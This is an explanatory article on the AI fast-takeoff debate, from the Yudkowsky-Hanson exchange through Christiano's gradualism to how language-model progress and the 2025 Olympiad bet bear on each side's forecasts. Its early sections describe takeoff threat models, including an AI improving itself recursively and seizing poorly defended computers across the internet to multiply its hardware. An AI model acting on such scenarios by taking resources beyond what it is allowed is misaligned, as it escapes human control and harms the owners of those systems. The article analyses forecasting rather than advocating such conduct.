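# How fast-takeoff proponents reinterpreted gradual language model progress

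## What is fast takeoff, and who expected it?

In AI forecasting, takeoff means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Authors define its start and end points differently, and they disagree widely about how long it will last. A fast takeoff is abrupt, and the term originally meant one lasting hours to weeks. In a gradual takeoff, which many authors call "slow", "soft" or "continuous", weaker systems change the economy a great deal before AI far beyond human ability exists.

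People also disagree about whether takeoff would be localized. In a localized takeoff, one project, or even one program, pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Otherwise, many firms and systems advance more or less together, and no single one ends up in charge.

The speed of takeoff matters a great deal to people who worry about AI safety. If AI ability rises gradually, engineers can find and fix faults in weaker systems, and governments have years to react. If it rises in a week inside one building, the system's builders need to have already solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend.

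The best-known advocate of the abrupt version is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He calls a takeoff that is both fast and localized "FOOM."

### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later published the exchange, along with the transcript of a live debate from June 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be a fast and local jump in capability, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system could quickly produce technology that people would need decades to invent, probably including molecular nanotechnology,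 the construction of machinery molecule by molecule. He suggested it might do this by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in seventy-two hours.

The mechanism behind fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to make the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an ordinary programming assignment. Someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI does so with the skills it already has. Its own memory happens to run on the old algorithm, so it can swap in the new one and start its next assignment with a slightly better mind.

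He argued that human progress has never worked like that. People invented writing and science, which made later inventions easier, but these did not change the brain that natural selection had given them. He compared human progress to investing the same sum in bonds every year, and self-improving AI to reinvesting the returns. He thought such a closed loop would either die out or run away, like the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which sustains itself only once there is enough uranium. The criticality threshold is the corresponding point for AI, at which each AI-made improvement leads to at least one more of equal size.

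Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a jump did not depend on self-improvement. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar gross anatomy, and by his figure the two species share 95 percent of their DNA, yet only humans have a technological civilization. He took this as a hint that general intelligence might resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in place. He called it only a light suggestion, since the two lineages separated long enough ago for many slow adaptations to accumulate. Another reason was spare computing power. He imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. If it seized poorly defended computers across the internet, it might have thousands of times the hardware within minutes, and that alone could carry it over the threshold.

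He also thought that a mind needed little hardware. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the chips of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, and he considered evolution a clumsy designer. A mind of roughly human power might therefore fit on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. He said this was a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

Together, these ideas form the scenario that has been associated with the theory ever since. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described it with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team, much like the hopeful AI projects of the time, has some deep new insights and combines them with other scientists' published work. After working privately for a while, the team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

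When Hanson calculated that the scenario required an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, Yudkowsky answered that it would more likely take years to bring the AI to the critical point, and that the steep growth would come only afterwards. He also wrote that his argument would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented.

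### Hanson's rival picture

Hanson also thought economic growth could accelerate sharply. He counted three great accelerations in history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and estimated that each had raised the world economy's growth rate at least a hundredfold. The two men argued over an extrapolation in which another acceleration would make the economy double every month. But Hanson disputed that a single project could use such an acceleration to become dominant.

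Hanson's evidence was what happened to the groups that were first in earlier transitions. Edinburgh gained something from being at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world, because it needed to trade with the rest of northern Europe and others could copy what it did. In the spread of farming, he saw a roughly even split between farmers who moved into new territory and locals who adopted the practice from them. Only the first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, which he attributed to how little those rivals could share or copy. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hanson quotes in his later post *Foom Debate, Again*, that the supply of analogies is unlimited and everybody has a favorite, with Hanson favoring farming and industry and the competitive economy of many AIs that they suggest. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's own analogy to chimpanzees.

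Hanson based the analogy on a theory of where innovation comes from. He asked readers to imagine a company that perfects a set of tools in secret, uses them to improve each other, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He thought minds, like cities, also improve through many details that depend on one another.

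Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, meaning the design of the learning and reasoning machinery, and that most of the architecture comes from a few deep insights, which a small team can have. Hanson held that a working mind also needs an enormous stock of content, and that whoever starts from nothing will lose to groups that pool their content.

They differed in the same way over whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky considered and rejected "a collective FOOM", in which many AIs and their owners would trade knowledge and skills and improve together. AI projects of the time mostly wrote their own code, and two systems that had each formed a concept of an apple would have stored it in incompatible forms. Hanson answered that nearly every technology starts with incompatible designs and later settles on standards, after which improvements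 spread. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance, thought somebody should be working on it, and told his 2011 audience that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

### Christiano and the case for weaker AI first

Hanson's forecast relied heavily on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than emulation. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives this as one reason for treating Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously, so he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what the world will look like when the danger arrives.

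Christiano argued in 2018 that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. He thought the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military strength, so the world would already be in upheaval by the time anything like superintelligence (AI much better than people at figuring things out in nearly every domain) appeared. As a test, he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. "Slow" is a slightly odd word for this view, since Christiano expects AI to transform the world sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, than Yudkowsky does.

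Christiano thought the history of technology was mostly on his side, with nuclear weapons the largest exception. He regarded the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument against him. He replied that evolution never selected apes for the ability to do science or run an economy, whereas human engineers would select AI for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be very useful. Yudkowsky did not accept that conclusion. He argued that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have hardly any of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, he remarked in 2021, but these were not prototypes that flew 80 percent slower.

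Neither man claimed to be certain that takeoff would be smooth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### What came instead: language models

The AI that reached the public in the 2020s was the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful. The network's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Developers collect text and split it into short pieces called tokens. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program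 then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process across trillions of tokens.

Such training is a form of imitation learning, which is learning by reproducing human examples. The correct prediction is almost always whatever a person wrote. Knowing some chemistry helps a network predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so a network that learns to predict text also acquires a good deal of knowledge and some skill at reasoning.

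After this stage, a network continues whatever text it receives, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of helpful replies. They also ask people to compare its answers and use those judgments for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

In 2024 companies began to rely on outcome-based reinforcement learning, which scores a model on whether it reaches a checkable result, whatever steps it took. Some sources call this RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and writes out its working at length. A checker looks only at the final answer, or runs the software against tests, and the training program reinforces whatever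 the successful attempts did. This doesn't require human examples of the reasoning. An LLM trained this way, which works through a problem at length before answering, is called a reasoning model.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could continue a passage or pick up a simple task from a few examples. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. How even these steps were depends on the measure, but the work took place in giant data centers, several companies released comparable models within months of one another, and the public was using each generation while the next was in training.

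### Proponents and critics

The people who still expect an abrupt takeoff differ in their views. Those of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are closest to Yudkowsky's. Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for a predicted moment when an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, reaches a conclusion much like Yudkowsky's for different reasons. He does not think that a fast takeoff requires recursive self-improvement or that LLMs will ever become superintelligent. He expects a future kind of AI, brain-like AGI, that learns the way the human brain does rather than mainly by imitating text. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence; Byrnes's bar for it includes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.) He cites the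 human cortex as proof that such a learning algorithm is possible. He estimates that a single consumer gaming chip could train this kind of AI to human level, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He calls these estimates guesses, and they rest on his opinions about what the brain computes.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He reports that most researchers in the field rate the old scenario somewhere between extremely unlikely and "already falsified".

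The proponents also responded to LLMs in different ways. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI abilities improved a lot without the self-improvement he once thought necessary for fast gains. Byrnes had less to take back because he expects superintelligence to come from some other kind of AI.

Two younger writers join Hanson and Christiano among the critics. Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, has argued that how language models turned out counts against parts of MIRI's earlier case. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, has criticized the analogy with human evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on.

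By the autumn of 2026, LLMs had been in wide commercial use for years. They had improved publicly with each generation, and no company had pulled far ahead of the others. Christiano's side had predicted roughly this. Yudkowsky's 2008 position did not rule it out, since he had allowed for years of ordinary work before the critical point, but it looked very different from the basement project he described. He and others who still expect an abrupt takeoff have had to explain what those years of gradual progress were evidence of.

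## How did the forecasts made before language models hold up?

Predictions written down beforehand test a theory better than explanations offered afterwards, because people can fit almost any theory to events they have already seen. The 2008 debate contains many such predictions, and Yudkowsky and Christiano added a few more in 2021. Nearly all of those settled so far are about developments before takeoff, such as which methods would work and how much hardware they would need. Forecasts of takeoff itself, including Yudkowsky's jump within weeks or hours and Christiano's four-year doubling of the world economy, are still unresolved.

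### The 2008 debate, item by item

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn scored the published debate between the two. Working from one book reduced the risk of picking only the good or bad predictions from two long careers. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had arrived since 2008, and asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. This test allows a verdict even when the losing prediction could still come true. 1a3orn skimmed the parts that seemed irrelevant and thought the most likely source of error was a missed statement.

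Yudkowsky won his argument with Hanson about Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its staff enter facts such as "Bob works as an engineer" by hand as logical statements linking symbols, and a program reasons over them. Hanson thought the collection was spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would have no knowledge of the real world, though it might still be able to count. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind, and today's language models do not use it.

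Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, while Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for being right, because both men had given very wide date ranges.

Hanson's forecast about sharing between AI systems held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to become less compatible for a while as they grew more sophisticated. He thought improvements to one AI's code would stay with that AI for much the same reason, although by 2011 he granted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. Designs have instead converged, as Hanson predicted. Most leading systems now use the same type of neural network, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks. They can adapt a language model to handle images,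 or merge two variants of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

The strongest criticism of Yudkowsky's forecasts concerned computing power. He held that the quality of a mind's design mattered more than its size or speed, so he estimated that a 1996 desktop might be enough to run one. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn thought this described the whole modern era, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which let it be much larger than it otherwise could have been. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Even AI companies trying to be frugal in 2023 were buying machines that 1a3orn estimated would have outperformed every supercomputer of 2008.

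Strictly, the desktop estimate is about what an ideal programmer could achieve, and nobody has refuted it. Yudkowsky later attributed the huge computing bills to researchers' cognitive limitations rather than any basic fact of computer science. He may be right, but that leaves the estimate with little value as a forecast. Anyone who used it in 2008 to predict what AI research would look like in 2020 would have expected something very different from what happened.

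The dispute over whether AI progress depends more on content or architecture was harder to call. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favor. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human content. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view, since their makers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn gave Hanson a fraction of a point, on the condition that language models matter more for future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does. Byrnes would probably disagree that they do, because he expects general intelligence to come from a different kind of AI.

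The other dispute was about how many insights separated the AI of the time from human level. Yudkowsky thought about ten, or perhaps only one or two. 1a3orn found recent progress closer to Hanson's view that there would be many small ones, and cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued in the debate that simple designs would work across many domains, and that GPT-3 confirmed it. 1a3orn searched the book and could not find that argument, though the argument's general tone did seem more like Yudkowsky than Hanson.

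1a3orn concluded that overall "Hanson probably does a little better than Yudkowsky", but thought the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how a reader weighs the items. 1a3orn also preferred Hanson's method, which relied on economic regularities that had already predicted other things, whereas Yudkowsky had drawn new inferences from human evolution and skull sizes.

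The points Hanson got right mainly concern whether takeoff will be localized. A project finds it harder to pull ahead of its rivals if they can copy its methods. If a powerful AI needs a great deal of hardware, a team in a basement has to buy or steal it, which takes time and is easier to notice. But none of these points measures how long AI would take to go from human ability to far beyond it, and an abrupt jump could also happen inside a giant data center. Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that a large agency would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. He didn't expect this and found it hard to analyze, but he said he could not rule it out.

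### Objections to the scores

Readers of the review disputed several verdicts, especially the one on sharing. One objected that averaging two networks works only if both started from the same partly trained network, so most language models cannot pool their knowledge this way. Another thought the point should go to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, which should surprise a follower of Hanson. Others cited successful experiments in merging language models and noted that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4.

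Language models from different companies store what they know in different internal forms, as Yudkowsky predicted. But because the models read and write ordinary language, one can learn from another's output without any translation between their internals. The main question in the 2008 debate was whether gains would stay inside one project, and Hanson's prediction that they would spread has held up much better.

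Readers also objected to the verdict on compute. One argued that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the methods if they had been sent today's chips, but might have gotten a long way on their own computers if they had been sent today's papers. Another pointed out that running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, and that a good language model fits on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that the models people ran on laptops in 2023 were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning, while Yudkowsky had been talking about a mind as capable as a human's on a 2008 computer.

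Another objection was that the review had read Hanson too kindly. His enthusiasm for Cyc came from a broader belief that intelligence requires a lot of custom engineering for each skill. If that were true, the objectors said, deep learning should hardly have worked at all. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism.

### Did Yudkowsky come off better than Hanson?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021, while arguing with Christiano, that events had supported his side more than Hanson's in their earlier debate. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky implied he had an excellent record, and mocked other forecasters for being slow, without publishing the dated probabilities that would let anyone check.

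The long discussion under Jotto999's post contains the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim. Zack M. Davis, a regular writer on the same forum, pointed out that Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive long before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could create human-level intelligence. Large language models refute the prediction about Cyc. They are also strong evidence against the remark about raw data, although people still dispute whether they have reached human-level intelligence. But Davis thought that judging afterwards whose worldview had fit events better was too subjective to count as a forecasting record. His objection applies equally to 1a3orn's method.

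In the same discussion, Christiano reviewed the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and credited each with some large wins. He thought Yudkowsky had been right that general methods would beat engineering for one field at a time, and far more right than Hanson about how soon AI would matter. Hanson had based his forecast of about three centuries on asking researchers how far their own fields had come. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, had estimated that her field had come 5 percent of the way to human-level analogical reasoning in twenty years. Christiano gave OpenAI's 2022 model ten of the letter puzzles used in that research, and it got nine right.

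But Christiano said Yudkowsky had been wrong about how AI would be built, with small teams racing ahead on clever ideas. By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars, and most of the difference between them came from how much each company was willing to spend. Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the idiot. If that were true, AI should pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, and Christiano thought it was not doing so in many fields. Of all the forecasts anyone has scored, this one is the most closely related to takeoff, because it concerns how fast AI crosses the human range.

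In defense of small teams, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, recalled that OpenAI had about thirty employees when it released GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. He expected groups of about ten to keep leading the field. Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka replied that he had moved away from his earlier view over the previous year but still thought small groups could stay within about twelve months of the leaders.

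Yudkowsky had few formal forecasts on record. A commenter found two of his bets in a public registry, and Yudkowsky had lost both. In 2022 he claimed credit for having implied that forecasters on the website Metaculus would soon move their expected date for general AI earlier, which they did. Another commenter replied that the forecast jumped around so much that almost anyone would have expected a five-year move at some point in the next three years. The forecast later went from 2036 to 2043 in about two months, then back to 2038.

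Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used Yudkowsky's forecasting record to argue in 2022 that people concerned about AI should not simply defer to his estimates of the danger. He called the record at best fairly mixed and thought Yudkowsky tended toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unfavorable examples because he thought Yudkowsky's admirers rarely mentioned them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that people who refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes were happy to count his informal failures. That is a fair complaint about some of the critics. Even if both count, the record is mixed, and Yudkowsky's successes are mostly about AI's importance and generality, where Christiano largely agrees with him.

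### Why Yudkowsky and Christiano found so little to bet on

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find predictions they disagreed about. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, without the upheaval that Christiano predicted would come first.

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, including test scores, translation, self-driving cars, investment and the value of companies. He expected to win by betting on steady trends, since he thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break. Yudkowsky, however, described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues to the end. Both men would therefore predict the next few years by extending straight lines. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find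 an event in the next five years that he considered 75 percent likely and Christiano considered 25 percent likely.

Christiano accepted that he and Yudkowsky might agree about the near future, but insisted that if they did, Yudkowsky could not look back in five years and claim that events had gone his way. By the same rule, Christiano cannot count ordinary growth in AI in his favor if Yudkowsky predicted it too.

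Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a few disagreements. Christiano said he would be surprised if romantic chatbots earned a billion dollars a year before self-driving cars earned ten billion. Yudkowsky leaned the other way, but they never agreed on odds. Yudkowsky also listed events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model and the economy doubling in four years. Christiano offered to bet on rapid growth, but he acknowledged under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that payment was a problem. Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world was close enough to rule out four more years of growth, and by then he would have little use for the money.

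### The Olympiad bet

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for high-school students. Contestants try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he put the chance of gold at 8 percent and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16 percent. Christiano proposed scoring the bet by likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable an outcome is on one view than on the other. Gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast, so it would earn him one bit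 of credit, a factor of two. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, earning him about an eighth of a bit.

Google's systems reached silver level in July 2024, solving four of the six problems. According to a commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), they spent up to three days on some of them, far longer than the rules of the bet allowed. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold. The announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced its own gold two days later. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems scored 35 out of 42 and solved every problem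 except the sixth.

Yudkowsky won. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. The sixth problem was the hardest under Christiano's 2022 definition, so neither winning system met the condition for his 4 percent forecast.

Yudkowsky's 16 percent was not a bold forecast, however, because he too thought gold was unlikely by 2025. Soon after Christiano's post, a trader pushed the prediction market down from 58 percent to 40, and another commenter gave 30 percent. Someone who gave 40 percent in 2022 outscored Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. Christiano admitted at the time that he was uneasy about holding the more unusual opinion.

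The result was also weaker evidence about takeoff than the two men's reputations might suggest. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30 percent to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the smooth scaling of machine learning does. But he noted that few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and a jump in a neglected field is weak evidence of whether crowded fields advance smoothly. He added that the field had little economic importance, which made it a poor guide to how much money would go into AI before takeoff.

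In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been faster than he had predicted, near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had also thought the most likely route to a gold medal was a more traditional theorem prover in a year when the threshold was low, but large language models won gold.

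There was little sign of a sudden jump in July 2025. Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That year's paper was unusually lopsided. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated five of the six problems easy or medium and gave the sixth his highest rating, which only two other problems since 2000 have received. By May, Google's Gemini model had already solved a harder problem than those five, from the American olympiad. Epoch AI thought the real gain was in reliability, because each system had to submit a single set of proofs and made no logical slips in the five it solved. Gold came sooner than either man had thought likely. It came a year after silver, from a kind of model that several companies were already improving in public.

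## What did fast-takeoff proponents concede about language models?

Since 2020, Yudkowsky and others who expect an abrupt takeoff have admitted that language models surprised them, mostly in how much AI could do by learning to predict text and how early it could do it. None of them gave up the claim that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research, or that alignment is very hard.

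### Yudkowsky and "Stack More Layers"

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Yudkowsky used the phrase "Stack More Layers" for the strategy of building a bigger version of the same network and training it for longer, with no new idea about how to make it think. In late 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted some of his arguments, discussed in writing how far this strategy could go. Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's.

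Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which he considered close to Christiano's. He credited Amodei because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. But he did not conclude from GPT-3 that developers could reach human-equivalent performance by extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. He said he had specific ideas beyond scaling about how to build general intelligence, but he kept them private because he thought publishing a correct theory would be a disservice to the world. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether his ideas were any better than scaling.

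Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, which abilities AI would have before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions, and said his model of the future wasn't supposed to produce them except in rare cases. It is therefore harder to accuse him of a failed forecast about language models, but he also can't claim to have expected them.

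That autumn, members of the forum LessWrong had heard that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would not be much larger than GPT-3. Yudkowsky pointed out that OpenAI could easily afford a network ten times the size. He guessed that if the company wasn't building one, it was because making networks bigger had basically stopped improving output quality at GPT-3's level. Other members replied that Altman had also indicated that GPT-4 would use much more computing power. Yudkowsky said that if OpenAI had found a way to do that without making the model bigger, this was a very different and "unnerving" development. Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality", and expected systems like it to improve smoothly up to human level.

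In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3. That month, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold" of general intelligence, and that this was not quite how he had expected things to go. He had expected more discoveries on the scale of the transformer, then a final one that produced something clearly general. Instead, he supposed, OpenAI had used basically the same architecture as GPT-3 with about twenty times as much computing power. In another interview, recorded the day after *Time* published his call for a halt to large training runs, he said that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this kind of AI would scale.

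This was a retreat from his 2008 emphasis on design over size. He now accepted that more computing power had improved an existing design more than he expected, and he was less sure that developers still needed a final discovery.

This did not make him more optimistic. If he had underestimated GPT-4, he could also be underestimating the next model, and he told Fridman he was trying not to be wrong in the same way again. He said he didn't know how capable GPT-5 would be, but he thought there was a more than 50% chance that it wouldn't end the world. His forecast for alignment hardly changed. When an interviewer suggested that training on human text made a good outcome more likely than training an AI with no contact with human psychology, he said it might be ten times more likely, but he thought the chance was close to zero either way. He compared a language model to an actress who can play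 anyone on the internet without becoming any of them.

### The gap between the village idiot and Einstein

One of Yudkowsky's admissions in 2021 bears more directly on the speed of takeoff. He told Ngo that he now thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which he had long called tiny, was "a little broader" than he had believed. DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best players, even after the company had an algorithm that improved with more computing power.

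A couple of years is much longer than the original timescale of weeks or hours. Yudkowsky qualified the concession, adding that AI was crossing such ranges faster over time and that Go had taken less time than chess. He also said it would be quite weird if AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies remained bad at science for long.

Ngo thought AI would be better at scientific research than a village idiot before anyone built general intelligence, just as narrow programs had become better than people at other tasks. Yudkowsky suspected that the standard method of training neural networks would stop improving before it reached the level of a village idiot if it did not produce much general intelligence along the way. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

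Yudkowsky's view has become difficult to defend. The language models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote complete proofs for unseen problems. Either they did this without much general intelligence, in which case the training method could achieve more than he suspected, or training had given them considerable general intelligence without the final discovery he had been waiting for. He had told Ngo, though, that a future model might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by recombining arguments from the internet, and that this would not enable it to do science. Olympiad proofs take more than recombining arguments, but solving problems set by other people is still some way from making discoveries.

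He also still expected business as usual before takeoff. He told Ngo he thought that until AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether, businesses would add the one thing an AI could do to industries that remained mostly human, and their owners would take the profits and stop there.

### Byrnes and other defenders

Byrnes made the broadest admission in 2023, in an exchange with Christiano on LessWrong. He was defending a fast takeoff, which he defined as less than two years between people widely knowing how the algorithms for general intelligence work and the upheaval he called the singularity. He wrote that everyone who had not expected language models to be so impressive or to improve so quickly, including himself, "is obligated to update on that."

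Byrnes conceded something about the abilities of language models, but refused to concede anything further on the basis of their revenue. Christiano had pointed out that they were earning roughly a billion dollars a year, and that this was rising quickly. Byrnes replied that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and that crude software had been doing some of its cheaper work since the 1990s. He argued that nobody sensible would have bet against a billion-dollar market for AI, so he learned nothing new when it arrived. He was mostly surprised that the revenue was so low.

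Byrnes still expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly helped smart people rather than replacing them. He also still expected a discontinuity when some other system could keep figuring things out indefinitely without getting off track, though he said he could be totally wrong. Two years later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he held the same basic view.

In a later discussion, a commenter defending fast takeoff called the smoothness so far "mildly surprising". The commenter said that hardly anyone had made strong predictions about this stage, because they expected rapid and discontinuous progress only once AI could do AI research. The commenter also offered to bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's central forecasts would fail, because companies were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value.

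The point about strong predictions is mostly fair, since Yudkowsky presented his remark about GPT-4 as a guess. But he had expected another major discovery before AI got anywhere near general intelligence, and Byrnes had not expected language models to get as good as they did. So some of what fast-takeoff proponents expected about the years before takeoff was wrong.

Another defender, writing in 2023, agreed that it is safer to build an AI that first learns to predict the world and only then learns to act in it than to train a network on more and more video games until it can handle real life. This person still expected superintelligence to arrive within weeks of human-level AI, saw nothing in recent events that made a FOOM harder, and thought things would probably turn out badly.

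Some readers thought Yudkowsky had admitted too little. One, who usually placed himself between Yudkowsky and Christiano, credited Christiano with being right that narrow AI would noticeably change the world first. He said it reflected poorly on Yudkowsky to have moved toward this view without acknowledging it. That criticism is a little harsh, because Yudkowsky had called GPT-3 evidence for a view close to Christiano's in 2021, and in 2023 he told Fridman's large audience that AI had not developed as he expected. But he described both as surprises about technology, and did not say that Christiano had been right about the economy or the shape of takeoff.

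### Barnett's argument about human values

Most of these concessions concern ability, but Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that the surprise should also have changed MIRI's opinion of alignment. In a footnote, Barnett quoted a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admitted that the two of them "didn't predict AI would achieve GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels" of language ability so early, for example before AI could match humans in general science. The colleague called this an update to some of their models of AI.

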